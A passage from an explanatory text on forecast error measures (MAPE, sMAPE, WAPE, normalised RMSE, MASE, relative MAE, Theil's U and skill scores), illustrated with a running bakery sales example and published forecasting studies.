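Cutting forecasts doesn't always lower the MAPE. If the first baker had cut all four holdout forecasts by 10%, the MAPE would have risen from 8.5% to 9.05%, because the bakery's sales don't vary enough for the cap on under-forecast errors to matter. The flaw is more serious when sales vary more.

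### The symmetric MAPE

The most popular fix for MAPE's asymmetry is the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE). Hyndman (2025), in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, traces the complaint about asymmetry back forty years to Scott Armstrong, and his earlier post on the blog Hyndsight, *Errors on percentage errors*, gives the details. In 1985 Armstrong noted that MAPE favours estimates below the actual, and he proposed an "adjusted MAPE". Spyros Makridakis made the same complaint in 1993 with an example. A forecast of 100 for an actual of 150 is 33% off, but a forecast of 150 for an actual of 100 is 50% off, although both miss by 50. Makridakis then proposed almost the same remedy, which he called symmetric MAPE, without crediting Armstrong.

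The sMAPE divides each error by the average of the actual and the forecast. For one period it is

200% × |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|)

Swapping the forecast and the actual doesn't change the sMAPE, so both of Makridakis's cases score 40%. The bakery's sMAPE is 8.2%, close to its MAPE.

The repair creates a different asymmetry. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 both have a percentage error of 10%, but their sMAPEs are 9.5% and 10.5%, because the higher forecast also raises the divisor. Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, showed that the gap is wide for large errors. For the same actual, a forecast of 190 scores 62% and a forecast of 10, which also misses by 90, scores 164%. They also showed that the sMAPE does not always rise with the error. A forecast of 50 misses by only 50 but scores 67%, more than the forecast of 190.

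Whether this matters depends on what the forecaster wants to be symmetric. Hyndman doesn't find the long argument over symmetry particularly useful, since the choice between absolute and percentage scales depends on the problem. A shop that loses more from empty shelves than from leftovers may even want a heavier penalty on under-forecasts. In the example with sales of 50, 100 or 150, the sMAPE favors forecasting 100, as its inventors hoped, with a score of 36% compared with 56% for forecasting 50.

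sMAPE fails when the actual is zero, because any positive forecast then scores 200%, whether it was one loaf or a thousand. For the special loaf, forecasting one loaf every day has an expected sMAPE of 119%, while forecasting zero every day has 90%, if a zero forecast for a zero actual counts as no error. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, collects such properties, including that the best forecast under sMAPE for count data is always a whole number, and concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous".

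Suilin proposed a modified version in 2017 that stops the divisor from falling below a fixed floor. Hewamalage and colleagues object that a sensible floor depends on the scale of the series, since a value that suits sales in the thousands is useless for data between 0 and 1. They add that nobody has worked out the statistical properties of the modified measure. Smyl (2025) proposed a "Sparse-Proof MAPE" for series with many zeros.

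A reader also needs to know which formula produced an sMAPE. Benito Flores published a version in 1986 that is half of Armstrong's, so the bakery's 8.2% would be 4.1% under his formula. Some versions leave out the absolute values in the divisor, which allows negative scores when the data or forecasts are negative. The M3-competition had some negative forecasts, and Hyndman could not reproduce its published sMAPE results with any of the definitions. Hyndman's 2006 paper with Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry backwards.

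### The median, other divisors and logarithms

Another repair takes the median of the percentage errors instead of their mean. The bakery's four percentage errors have a median of 7%. Adding the power cut's error of 4,900% raises the median to 8% and the MAPE to 987%. Armstrong and Collopy recommended this median absolute percentage error. It is stable because it ignores the size of the worst errors, so a method that is very inaccurate on two days in five can still score well. It does not help with the special loaf, because more than half of the actuals are zero.

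A forecaster can also divide the error by the forecast instead of the actual. Green and Tashman (2009) asked forecasters which denominator a percentage error should have, and *Error measures* notes that some prefer the forecast. Dividing by the forecast gives the bakery an error of 8.0%. It also avoids most divisions by zero, since few forecasts are exactly zero.

But dividing by the forecast favours high forecasts. The error on an over-forecast can't exceed 100%, while the error on an under-forecast has no limit. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) confirms Gneiting's result that the best forecast is again a weighted median, this time weighted by y. For the baker who sells 50, 100 or 150 loaves, every forecast from 100 to 150 has the same expected score, 33.3%, while forecasting 50 scores 100%. In Gneiting's simulation, the "optimist", who forecast 5 every day for values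 that averaged about 1, scored best on this measure among the original three forecasters.

Other forecasters divide by whichever is larger, the forecast or the actual. SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* (2010) reprints one practitioner's method, which adds up the absolute errors, divides the total by the sum of the larger values and subtracts the result from 100%. For the bakery, the error is 32/420, or 7.6%, and the "accuracy" is 92.4%. The error can never exceed 100%, which makes it easy to present. But very bad over-forecasts get similar errors, 90% for a forecast of ten times the actual and 99% for one of a hundred times.

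Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, replaces the percentage error with the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual. A forecast of twice the actual gives 0.69 and a forecast of half the actual gives −0.69, so errors by the same factor have the same size in either direction. For the bakery, the four values are 0.140, −0.051, 0.077 and −0.062. The square root of their average square is 0.089, which is equivalent to missing by a factor of about 1.09, or roughly 9%.

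Tofallis tested the log ratio on simulated data in which the errors grew in proportion to the values, and found that it picked the right model far better than MAPE did. Minimizing the squared log ratios also gives a forecast with a known meaning, the geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm). For the baker who sells 50, 100 or 150 loaves, it is 91, much nearer to the average of 100 than the 50 that MAPE favours. It is still below the average, so forecasts added up over a month will give too low a total. The log ratio, like MAPE, is also undefined when an observation is zero.

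### Where MAPE reads well

MAPE works best for positive data that stay far from zero. Kolassa's example of a lognormal distribution, a common model for positive data with occasional high values, allows a more exact statement. Its spread parameter σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the data, and for small values it is close to the standard deviation as a share of the mean. The mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the average logarithm, and the forecast with the lowest MAPE is exp(μ − σ²). The ratio of the two is exp(−1.5σ²), so the distortion depends only on the spread:

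| Spread σ | Best forecast under MAPE, compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% below |
| 0.3 | 13% below |
| 0.5 | 31% below |
| 1 | 78% below |

Kolassa's example has σ = 1, with a mean of 4.5, a median of 2.7 and a best forecast under MAPE of 1.0. The bakery's training sales vary by about 6% around their average, so the distortion would be about half a per cent, too small to notice. The distortion depends on the variation the forecaster can't predict. A bakery that sells twice as much every Saturday has variable sales, but if the forecasting method accounts for Saturdays, the distribution for any given day is narrow.

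Averaging percentages over several products, regions or shops gives a tiny item as much weight as a huge one. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares invented scenarios for areas of different sizes. In the baseline, every area has an error of 2%. In another scenario, the errors shrink everywhere except in the smallest area, and the MAPE rises to 2.5%. In a third, most errors shrink but the largest area becomes much less accurate, and the MAPE falls slightly to 1.97%. A loss function that accounts for size ranks the scenarios in the opposite order, although, according to the paper, the function's values have no intuitive meaning, unlike percentages.

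When MAPE is used on one series with suitable data, the remaining risk is that the forecast is systematically low, which measuring bias would reveal. In slides for the software company SAP (2016), Kolassa advises anyone who must report MAPE to report bias as well. Qu (2026), in *Beyond Forecast Accuracy*, also recommends measuring bias, since the same MAPE can have very different implications for different businesses.

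Bias should be reported as the mean error, either in units or as a share of average sales, and not as the average of the signed percentage errors. The bakery's signed percentage errors are −15%, 5%, −8% and 6%, which average −3%, but its forecasts were too high by an average of 2 loaves, or 2% of its average sales of 100. The average percentage gives too much weight to the low-selling first day, just as the MAPE does.

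A fair summary of the bakery's four days is "MAPE 8.5%, forecasts 2% too high on average". For the other baker, the summary would be "MAPE 38.9%, forecasts 50% too low" for the forecast of 50 loaves and "MAPE 44.4%, no bias" for the forecast of 100. Few managers who saw both the MAPE and the bias would choose the forecast with the lower MAPE.

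## Dividing by the total or the average level: WAPE and normalised RMSE

Most of MAPE's faults come from dividing each day's error by that day's sales. The baker can avoid them by adding up the errors first and dividing once, by total sales. The result is the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE):

WAPE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

The bakery's absolute errors add up to 32 loaves and its sales to 400, so its WAPE is 32/400, or 8%. Dividing both totals by the number of days doesn't change the ratio, so WAPE also equals the MAE divided by average sales, or 8/100. Forecasters also call it WMAPE, normalised MAE or the MAD/mean ratio, where MAD (mean absolute deviation) is another name for the MAE.

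The word "weighted" refers to another way of calculating the same number. Take each day's percentage error and multiply it by that day's share of total sales. The day's sales cancel, leaving its error divided by the total:

(y₁ / total sales) × (|e₁| / y₁) = |e₁| / total sales

| Holdout day | Percentage error | Share of total sales | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
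| 3 | 8% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 8.0% |

MAPE gives every day a weight of 25%. It is higher than WAPE, at 8.5%, because the largest percentage error fell on the day with the lowest sales.

### Reading a WAPE

A WAPE of 8% means that the baker's absolute errors added up to 8% of the loaves sold. Of the 32 loaves of error, 20 were over-forecasts (5% of sales) and 12 were under-forecasts (3% of sales). The two shares add up to the WAPE, and the difference between them is the bias of 2%, so a reader who knows the WAPE and the bias can work out both shares.

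A WAPE can exceed 100%, so "share" is a slightly loose word for it. If the baker had forecast 240 loaves every day, the errors would have added up to 560 loaves, or 140% of sales. Companies that report 100% minus the WAPE as "accuracy" would get −40% in this case.

Forecasting zero every day gives a WAPE of 100%, because the errors then add up to total sales. This holds for any series without negative values, as long as the bakery sells something during the test. MAPE also gives 100% for a zero forecast, but only if there are sales every day. A method with a WAPE above 100% therefore has a larger total error than forecasting zero every day. For a bakery that sells about 100 loaves a day, a WAPE below 100% is very easy to achieve.

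### The case for WAPE over MAPE

Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*, recommended the ratio as an alternative to MAPE. They said it can be read as a weighted average of percentage errors, and gave three other advantages: it suits inventory decisions, it doesn't bias the choice of method, and it works when sales are at or near zero.

Leftover bread costs the bakery money by the loaf, so 12 unsold loaves cost as much after a day with sales of 80 as after a day with sales of 120. WAPE counts the two errors equally, while MAPE counts the first more heavily.

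The example of the baker in the other town shows how WAPE and MAPE differ in bias. MAPE was lowest for a forecast of 50 loaves. The expected WAPE is 50% for a forecast of 50, 33% for 100 and 50% for 150, so it is lowest for the forecast that equals average sales.

The power cut that raised the first bakery's MAPE to 987% raises its WAPE only from 8% to 32%. If the bakery had sold nothing that day, the WAPE would be 33%.

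The claim about bias needs a qualification. On the same days WAPE ranks methods exactly as MAE does, so it favours the median, which is zero for the special loaf. *Error measures* therefore lists WAPE among the measures that can be seriously misleading for counts. The table gives the expected scores of three constant forecasts for the special loaf, with the RMSE divided by average sales for comparison:

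| Forecast for every day | WAPE | RMSE / average sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 163% |
| 0.6 | 110% | 129% |
| 1 | 116% | 145% |

A forecast of zero sales for the special loaf has the lowest WAPE, and the correct average has the second lowest. The RMSE favours the average. WAPE usually avoids division by zero for such products, but it still rewards forecasts that are too low. It can also be undefined if the test is short, since the special loaf has a 9% chance of selling nothing on four successive days.

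### Adding 900 loaves

Suppose a hospital places a standing order for 900 loaves a day. The baker knows about it in advance and adds 900 to every forecast. Sales on the four holdout days become 980, 1,020, 1,000 and 1,000, and the forecasts become 992, 1,014, 1,008 and 994. The errors don't change, so the MAE is still 8 loaves. But total sales are now 4,000, so the WAPE falls from 8% to 0.8%.

The part of sales that was hard to predict is as hard as ever, and the baker's method predicts it no better. The naive forecast would do no worse either, because yesterday's sales now include the 900 loaves too. MAPE has the same weakness and also falls to 0.8%. If the original bakery lost a customer who always bought 60 loaves a day, its WAPE would rise to 20%.

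Many real series contain a large, steady part of this kind. A city's electricity demand never comes close to zero, so even a crude forecast of it has a small percentage error. Sales of a product that a few people buy on impulse lack this steady part.

The 0.8% figure still describes the business correctly, and it may be useful to a manager deciding whether forecast errors are worth worrying about. But it doesn't measure how much of the predictable variation the method captured.

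### Training average or holdout average

WAPE divides the mean absolute error by average sales in the holdout period. Petropoulos and Kourentzes (2015) instead divided by average sales in the training period, a version that Hewamalage and colleagues list as the scaled MAE. For the bakery, both averages are 100, so both versions give 8%. They differ when the level of sales changes between the two periods.

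Suppose a growing bakery sells an average of 100 loaves a day in its first year, 150 in the second, 200 in the third and 250 in the fourth. Each year the baker tests the method on that year's sales, using all earlier years for training, and the MAE is always 8 loaves:

| Test year | Holdout average | Training average | MAE / holdout average | MAE / training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 5.3% | 8.0% |
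| 3 | 200 | 125 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 250 | 150 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Both percentages fall each year even though the method misses by the same number of loaves. The version based on the training period also depends on how far back the records go. Without the first year's records, the training average for the test in year 3 would be 150 and the error would be 5.3% instead of 6.4%. *Are you sure you're precise?*, a Modern Forecasting blog post on accuracy measures, recommends care with the training average because, on a series with a trend, the value can change dramatically as new data arrive.

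If errors grow with sales, dividing by the holdout average works better. With errors of 8% of sales, the MAE in the three test years would be 12, 16 and 20 loaves. Dividing by the holdout average gives 8% each time, while dividing by the training average gives 12%, 12.8% and 13.3%, as if the method were getting worse.

A single extreme day changes the holdout average, and so the divisor for all the other days. If a festival orders 1,000 loaves in advance for a fifth day and the baker forecasts exactly 1,000, the WAPE falls from 8% to 2.3%, even though the forecasts for the ordinary days haven't changed. Hewamalage and colleagues consider WAPE worse than MAPE in this respect, because an extreme value distorts only its own day's term in the MAPE. They suggest leaving outliers out of the divisor, and using averages over a moving window for series with strong trends.

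### Normalised RMSE

Forecasters also divide the RMSE by a typical value of the data and call the result the normalised RMSE (NRMSE or nRMSE). The name doesn't identify the divisor. According to permetrics' *NRMSE*, a documentation page for a software library, there is no consensus on the divisor, so the library offers four. It calculates all four from the actuals so that nobody can improve a score by manipulating the divisor.

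The bakery's RMSE is 8.37 loaves. Suppose its oven can bake at most 160 loaves a day. The table divides the RMSE by four quantities, taken first from the holdout period and then from the training period:

| Divisor | Holdout value | NRMSE | Training value | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 160 | 5.2% | 160 | 5.2% |
| Mean | 100 | 8.4% | 100 | 8.4% |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 40 | 20.9% | 16 | 52% |
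| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 59% | 5.8 | 143% |

The same four forecasts can correctly be given an NRMSE anywhere from 5% to 143%, depending on what the RMSE is divided by.

Dividing the RMSE by the mean gives a measure much like WAPE, except that large errors count for more. It has the same main weakness, because adding 900 loaves to every day lowers it from 8.4% to 0.84%. It also changes with the seasons. In *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan*, Urhuerhi, Udomboso and Sigauke (2025) used it to judge forecasts of the hourly strength of sunlight in a Nigerian city. For total sunlight on a level surface, the NRMSE was 0.12 in the dry season and 0.27 in the wet season. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of predicting clouds. Part of it may come from the divisor, since clouds also lower average sunlight, which raises the ratio even if the error in watts stays the same.

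The range doesn't change when the baker adds 900 loaves to every day. *Feature Engineering and Forecasting via Derivative-free Optimization and Ensemble of Sequence-to-sequence Networks* (2019), a study of wind forecasting, uses the range as the divisor.

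## Dividing by the error of a simple forecast: MASE, relative MAE and skill scores

A standing order for 900 loaves a day cuts the bakery's WAPE from 8% to 0.8% without improving the forecasts. Dividing by the average size of the change in sales from one day to the next avoids this, because adding 900 to every day doesn't change the differences between days. That average is also the error of the naive forecast, so dividing by it shows how the method's errors compare with those of a forecast that takes no skill.

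### The mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and considered it the best measure available. With y₁ to yₙ now standing for the training observations, the formula is

training naive MAE = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

MASE = holdout MAE / training naive MAE

Over the eight training days, the bakery's sales changed by an average of 10 loaves from one day to the next (10, 12, 10, 6, 12, 8 and 12). The baker's average miss in the holdout period was 8 loaves, or 80% of that average change, so the MASE is 0.8.

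MASE doesn't need a scale with a true zero. If a temperature forecast misses by 2 degrees Celsius and the temperature usually changes by 4 from day to day, the ratio is 0.5. In Fahrenheit the two figures are 3.6 and 7.2, and the ratio is still 0.5. MASE also works when the data contain zeros or negative values. Hyndman and Koehler tested MASE alongside the measures that other researchers had recommended for comparing accuracy over many series. They used the Disney returns, the lubricant sales and an M3 series in which some neighbouring values were equal, and only MASE gave usable figures for all three.

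The formula fails only if the training values never change, because the divisor is then zero. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set MASE to zero in such cases, which gives even a bad forecast a perfect score.

Dividing each day's error by the naive forecast's error on the same day fails when the naive forecast is exactly right. On the fourth holdout day the bakery sold 100 loaves, the same as the day before, so the baker would have to divide an error of 6 by zero. Near misses by the naive forecast give huge ratios. Hyndman and Koehler point out that the distribution of such ratios has an undefined mean and infinite variance, so their average may not settle down however many days the baker collects.

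Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, checked how the choice of error measure affects the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of whether two methods differ in accuracy. In 10,000 simulations with 1,000 forecasts each, the test behaved as theory predicts for squared errors, absolute errors and absolute scaled errors, but not for MAPE, sMAPE or errors divided by the naive error of the same period. MASE divides every error on a series by the same number, so the test works as well with MASE as with the MAE.

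### Seasonal and squared versions

If sales follow a weekly pattern, yesterday is a poor guide to today and last week's value is a better one. The seasonal version of MASE therefore divides by the average difference between observations one season apart:

seasonal MASE = holdout MAE / average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| in the training period

where m is the number of periods in a season, 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern or 12 for monthly data with a yearly one. The bakery's eight training days contain only one pair of days a week apart, with sales of 105 and 107. The divisor is 2 loaves, and the seasonal MASE is 8/2, or 4. The forecasts are no worse than before, but the divisor now depends on one lucky pair of days. The baker would need months of records to use this version safely.

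Authors don't always choose m as a reader would expect. The organisers of the M4 competition used m = 4 for quarterly data and m = 12 for monthly data, but m = 1 rather than 52 for weekly data. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, learned the values only after it had ended.

The squared version, RMSSE, divides the holdout RMSE by the square root of the average squared change in the training period. The bakery's seven squared changes add up to 732, which gives a divisor of 10.2 loaves and an RMSSE of 8.37/10.2, or 0.82.

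The choice between the two versions matters most for goods that sell rarely. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which forecast scores best, so MASE favours the median, as MAE does, and RMSSE favours the mean. For the special loaf, which sells 0.6 a day on average, the expected scores with a long training period are:

| Forecast for every day | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

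A baker who never baked the special loaf could report a MASE of 0.79, which looks like a clear improvement on the naive forecast.

### Relative MAE

The training period may be calmer or rougher than the holdout period. A forecaster can instead give the simple forecast the same test as the method:

relative MAE = method's MAE / simple forecast's MAE on the same holdout days

If the baker forecast all four days at the end of the training period, the comparison should be with a naive forecast made at the same time. That forecast is 107 loaves for every day, and its absolute errors are 27, 13, 7 and 7 loaves, an average of 13.5. The relative MAE is 8/13.5, or 0.59. If the baker made a new forecast each evening, the naive forecast should be updated each evening too. Its absolute errors are then 27, 40, 20 and 0 loaves, an average of 21.75, and the relative MAE is 0.37.

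The naive forecast does worse with newer information because the bakery's sales bounced between 80 and 120 in the holdout period. A forecast that follows each bounce a day late is wrong in both directions, whereas 107 was near the middle of that range.

The bakery's sales changed more than twice as much from day to day in the holdout period as in the training period, 21.75 loaves against 10. This extra variation counts against the method in MASE, whereas relative MAE adjusts for it. Armstrong and Collopy gave one reason for comparing a model's errors with another model's as the fact that a series that changes a lot over the forecast horizon is harder for both models to predict.

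The drawback is that the divisor now comes from the holdout period alone, here four days. Hyndman and Koehler object that a forecaster needs several forecasts of the same series to calculate a relative MAE. MASE can scale even a single error, so the first day's miss of 12 loaves becomes 1.2.

### Theil's U2

Economists have long used a similar ratio based on squared errors, called Theil's U2 after the econometrician Henri Theil. In its simple form, U2 is the method's RMSE divided by the RMSE of the naive forecast updated each period. A value of 1 means the method did as well as forecasting no change. The updated naive forecast has an RMSE of 26.1 loaves on the bakery's holdout days, so U2 is 8.37/26.1, or 0.32. The usual textbook formula first divides each error by the previous day's actual value, in both the numerator and the denominator, and gives 0.28 for the bakery.

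Another coefficient named after Theil, U1, divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean square of the actuals and the root mean square of the forecasts. U1 lies between 0 and 1 and does not compare the forecast with a naive one. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, a guide for university teachers, warns that some textbooks present only U1 and others only U2, so readers may not know there are two.

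The guide includes an example in which U1 favours the less accurate forecasts. The actuals alternate between −1 and 1. One set of forecasts is zero in all periods but the last and misses by about 1 each time. The other is always three times the actual and misses by 2. U2 is about 0.5 for the closer forecasts and 1 for the others, but U1 is 0.96 for the closer forecasts and 0.5 for the others. The bakery's U1 is 0.04, which looks very good only because the divisor is about 203 loaves.

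### Skill scores and out-of-sample R-squared

Weather forecasters usually turn the ratio round, so that a higher number is better:

skill score = 1 − method's error / simple forecast's error

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and a forecast with the same error as the simple one scores 0. Worse forecasts score below 0, with no lower limit. The bakery's relative MAE of 0.59 becomes a skill score of 0.41, meaning that the method's MAE was 41% lower than the simple forecast's.

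The out-of-sample R-squared is a skill score that uses squared errors, with the training average as the simple forecast. Here that forecast is 100 loaves every day. It misses by 20, 20, 0 and 0, so its MSE is 200. The method's MSE is 70, so R-squared is 1 − 70/200 = 0.65.

R-squared makes the method look better than RMSE or MAE does. Against the same constant forecast of 100 loaves, the method's MSE is 65% lower, its RMSE is 41% lower and its MAE is 20% lower. The difference between 65% and 41% comes from taking the square root of the MSE ratio. The difference between 41% and 20% comes from the two misses of 20 loaves, which count for more when squared.

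Some forecasters use the holdout average instead of the training average. For the bakery, both are 100. When they differ, using the holdout average gives a lower score, because no constant forecast has a smaller squared error on the holdout days. The holdout average is also a little unfair as a benchmark, since nobody knows it in advance.

The training average is a weak benchmark when the level of sales shifts. Suppose sales average 100 in the training period and 150 in the holdout period, with independent daily variation with a standard deviation of 10. Forecasting the training average has an MSE of 50² + 10², or 2,600. A method with an RMSE of 20 then has an R-squared of 0.85, even though the naive forecast, updated daily, would have an RMSE of only about 14.

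### Several scores for the same four forecasts

| Measure | Simple forecast | Its error | Method's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | Naive, one day ahead, training days | 10 (MAE) | 8 | 0.80 |
| RMSSE | Naive, one day ahead, training days | 10.2 (RMSE) | 8.37 | 0.82 |
| Relative MAE | 107 loaves on all holdout days | 13.5 (MAE) | 8 | 0.59 |
| Relative MAE | Naive, updated daily, holdout days | 21.75 (MAE) | 8 | 0.37 |
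| Theil's U2 | Naive, updated daily, holdout days | 26.1 (RMSE) | 8.37 | 0.32 |
| R-squared | Training average, holdout days | 200 (MSE) | 70 | 0.65 |

All six scores are correct, but they differ even though the method's errors are the same in every row, so none measures only the quality of the forecast. R-squared is the only one for which higher is better, so a reader who mistakes it for an error ratio would think the method had removed 35% of the MSE instead of 65%.

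Which score the baker should report depends on how the baker uses the forecast. A baker who orders flour for the next four days using one forecast should compare it with holding the last value, and report 0.59. A baker who decides each evening how much to bake should report 0.37, and should also mention that a constant forecast of 100 loaves has a relative MAE of 0.8. A reader who sees only the 0.37 will greatly overrate the method.

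### What a MASE of 1 means

A MASE of 1 means that the method's average absolute error in the holdout period equals the average absolute one-step change in the training period. *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025), which forecasts death rates in 30 countries, gives the usual explanation that a forecast is more accurate than the naive benchmark if its MASE is below 1 and less accurate if it is above 1. The formula doesn't establish this for the holdout period, because it uses the naive forecast's error only from the training period.

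The divisor in that paper is the average difference between values 52 weeks apart. A seasonal naive forecast made up to a year ahead also uses the value from 52 weeks earlier, so the usual reading holds as long as the holdout period is about as changeable as the training period.

It fails when the divisor looks one step ahead and the forecasts look further. On a random walk, where the naive forecast is the best there is, its error one step ahead is one random shock and its error h steps ahead is the sum of h shocks. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, their sum has a variance of hσ² and a standard deviation of σ√h. With normal shocks the average absolute error grows in the same proportion, so the expected MASE at horizon h is about √h:

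| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASE of the best possible forecast | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.81 |

Over six steps, the best possible forecast of a random walk has a MASE of about 1.8 when the divisor is the one-step error, so it would fail if the pass mark were 1. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) uses a one-step divisor with long horizons and warns in its appendix that MASE then usually exceeds 1, even for models that predict well.

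A MASE of 1 at one step ahead may or may not leave room for improvement, depending on the series. Castle and colleagues calculated the approximate expected MASE of the naive forecast for several kinds of series. It is 1 for a random walk, where no forecast can do better, and also for independent random values around a fixed level, where forecasting the average is clearly better. The forecaster needs to know about the series to tell which case applies.

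### Checking the M4 results

The M4 competition provides a test of this arithmetic. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) lists its horizons as six years for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly ones and 18 months for monthly ones. *FFORMPP* (2019) gives the MASE of the three best entries. For quarterly and monthly data, the divisor is a seasonal difference. In a random walk, the change over four quarters is typically √4 = 2 times the change over one, and the change over 12 months is typically √12 ≈ 3.46 times the change over one. For quarterly data, the square roots of 1 to 8 average 2.04, and dividing by 2 gives 1.02. For monthly data, the square roots of 1 to 18 average 2.94, and dividing by 3.46 gives 0.85.

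| Series | Horizons | Divisor | Random walk, best possible | Three best M4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 to 6 | 1-year change | 1.81 | 2.98 to 3.13 |
| Quarterly | 1 to 8 | 4-quarter change | 1.02 | about 1.12 |
| Monthly | 1 to 18 | 12-month change | 0.85 | about 0.89 |

MASE differs between the monthly, quarterly and yearly data mainly because the horizons and divisors differ. Most of the pattern also appears in the random-walk column, where the forecasts are the best possible in all three rows. Someone who read MASE as a grade would wrongly conclude that the world's best forecasters did well on monthly data, slightly failed on quarterly data and did very badly on yearly data.

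The yearly scores are still much higher than a random walk would give, and growth is one likely reason. If sales rise by a steady 5% a year, the yearly changes grow too, but the training average includes the small changes from the early years. After 30 years, next year's change is 1.95 times the average past change, and after 60 years it is 3.2 times. Castle and colleagues calculated a similar effect for series with random but stable growth rates, where the MASE of the naive forecast rises very roughly in proportion to the length of the series.

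The effect is even larger over six years. In the example with 30 years of training data, the naive forecast would have a MASE of 7.4. A method that removed 60% of that error would be a great success, yet it would score about 3.0. A minority of series with very small divisors could also have raised the M4 average for yearly series, since it is a plain average of 23,000 ratios.

### When the divisor is unreliable

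A divisor calculated from a short training period is an uncertain estimate. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with older methods on 7,200 simulated series. Because they could generate as many series as they liked from the same process, they could measure how much the divisor varied. With 24 months of training data, the seasonal divisor is calculated from only 12 differences. In one of their two seasonal processes, its standard deviation across simulated series was 33% of its average.

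Suppose a forecast's MASE should be 0.8. If the divisor is a third too large, the reported MASE will be 0.6, which looks excellent. If the divisor is a third too small, the same errors will give a MASE of 1.2, which looks worse than the benchmark.

With 200 months of data, the variation in that process fell to 9%. In the other seasonal process, whose level, trend and seasonal pattern drift over time, it stayed between 34% and 44% at every length tested. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore call the absolute levels of MASE imprecise in these cases. Their comparisons between methods were much less affected, because a bad divisor affects every method on a series equally, but this doesn't help a forecaster who has only one method.

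The bakery's divisor is the average size of seven changes, which happen to be very even, between 6 and 12 loaves. If the changes were normally distributed, the average size of seven independent ones would have a standard error of about 29%. Neighbouring changes aren't quite independent, because they share a day.

Even long series can have a divisor that doesn't match the holdout period. In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) sorted 47,992 monthly M4 series into ten groups at each horizon by how much past values reveal about later ones in the training data. The seasonal naive forecast had a median MASE of 0.84 in the least predictable group and 1.24 in the most predictable one. For normal errors, the median absolute error is about 85% of the average, so a well-matched divisor would give a median MASE of roughly 0.84.

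Most readers would expect a figure lower than 1.24 for the most predictable series. Catt attributes it to the very small seasonal naive errors that strongly seasonal series have in training, which inflate MASE even where the holdout errors are small. The median MASE of exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method, fell from 0.73 to 0.52 between the same two groups. Because the benchmark's own score changed by almost half, a MASE of 1 can't have meant the same thing in all ten groups.

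### Averaging ratios over many series

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that the average MASE is a bad choice for a company that wants one figure for hundreds of products. Suppose a method halves the benchmark's error on one product and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, so the method appears 25% worse than the benchmark. If the roles are exchanged, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the average is again 1.25, so the benchmark appears 25% worse than the method.

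Davydenko and Fildes's second criticism is that a small divisor can inflate the average MASE. Suppose nine of ten products have a MASE of 0.8, but the tenth product's training sales hardly moved, so its divisor is half a loaf and an error of 8 loaves gives a ratio of 16. The average MASE is then 2.3, although the method beat the benchmark on nine of the ten products. Davydenko and Fildes expect such cases mainly in short series.

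They recommend the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios and converts the result back. The recipe in Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, takes the relative MAE r of each series on the holdout data, weights its logarithm by the number of forecasts n, and combines the k series:

average relative MAE = exp((n₁ ln r₁ + n₂ ln r₂ + … + nₖ ln rₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ))

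Ratios of 0.5 and 2 now average to 1, whichever method is the benchmark. The ten products average 1.08, still above 1 but far below 2.3. For data with outliers, they advise leaving out the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted logarithms. The same trimming would bias an average MASE, because MASE values have a lopsided distribution.

They tried the measures on 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Software forecast each product's sales a month ahead, and managers then changed 4,779 of the 6,882 forecasts. The question was whether the managers' changes improved accuracy.

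| Measure, changed forecasts only | Software | After managers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Average MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE (software = 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The managers' changes made the forecasts worse as measured by MAPE, but cut the error by about 6% as measured by average MASE and by 10% as measured by the geometric mean. Upward changes alone left MASE at 0.97 but cut the error by 4% as measured by the geometric mean.

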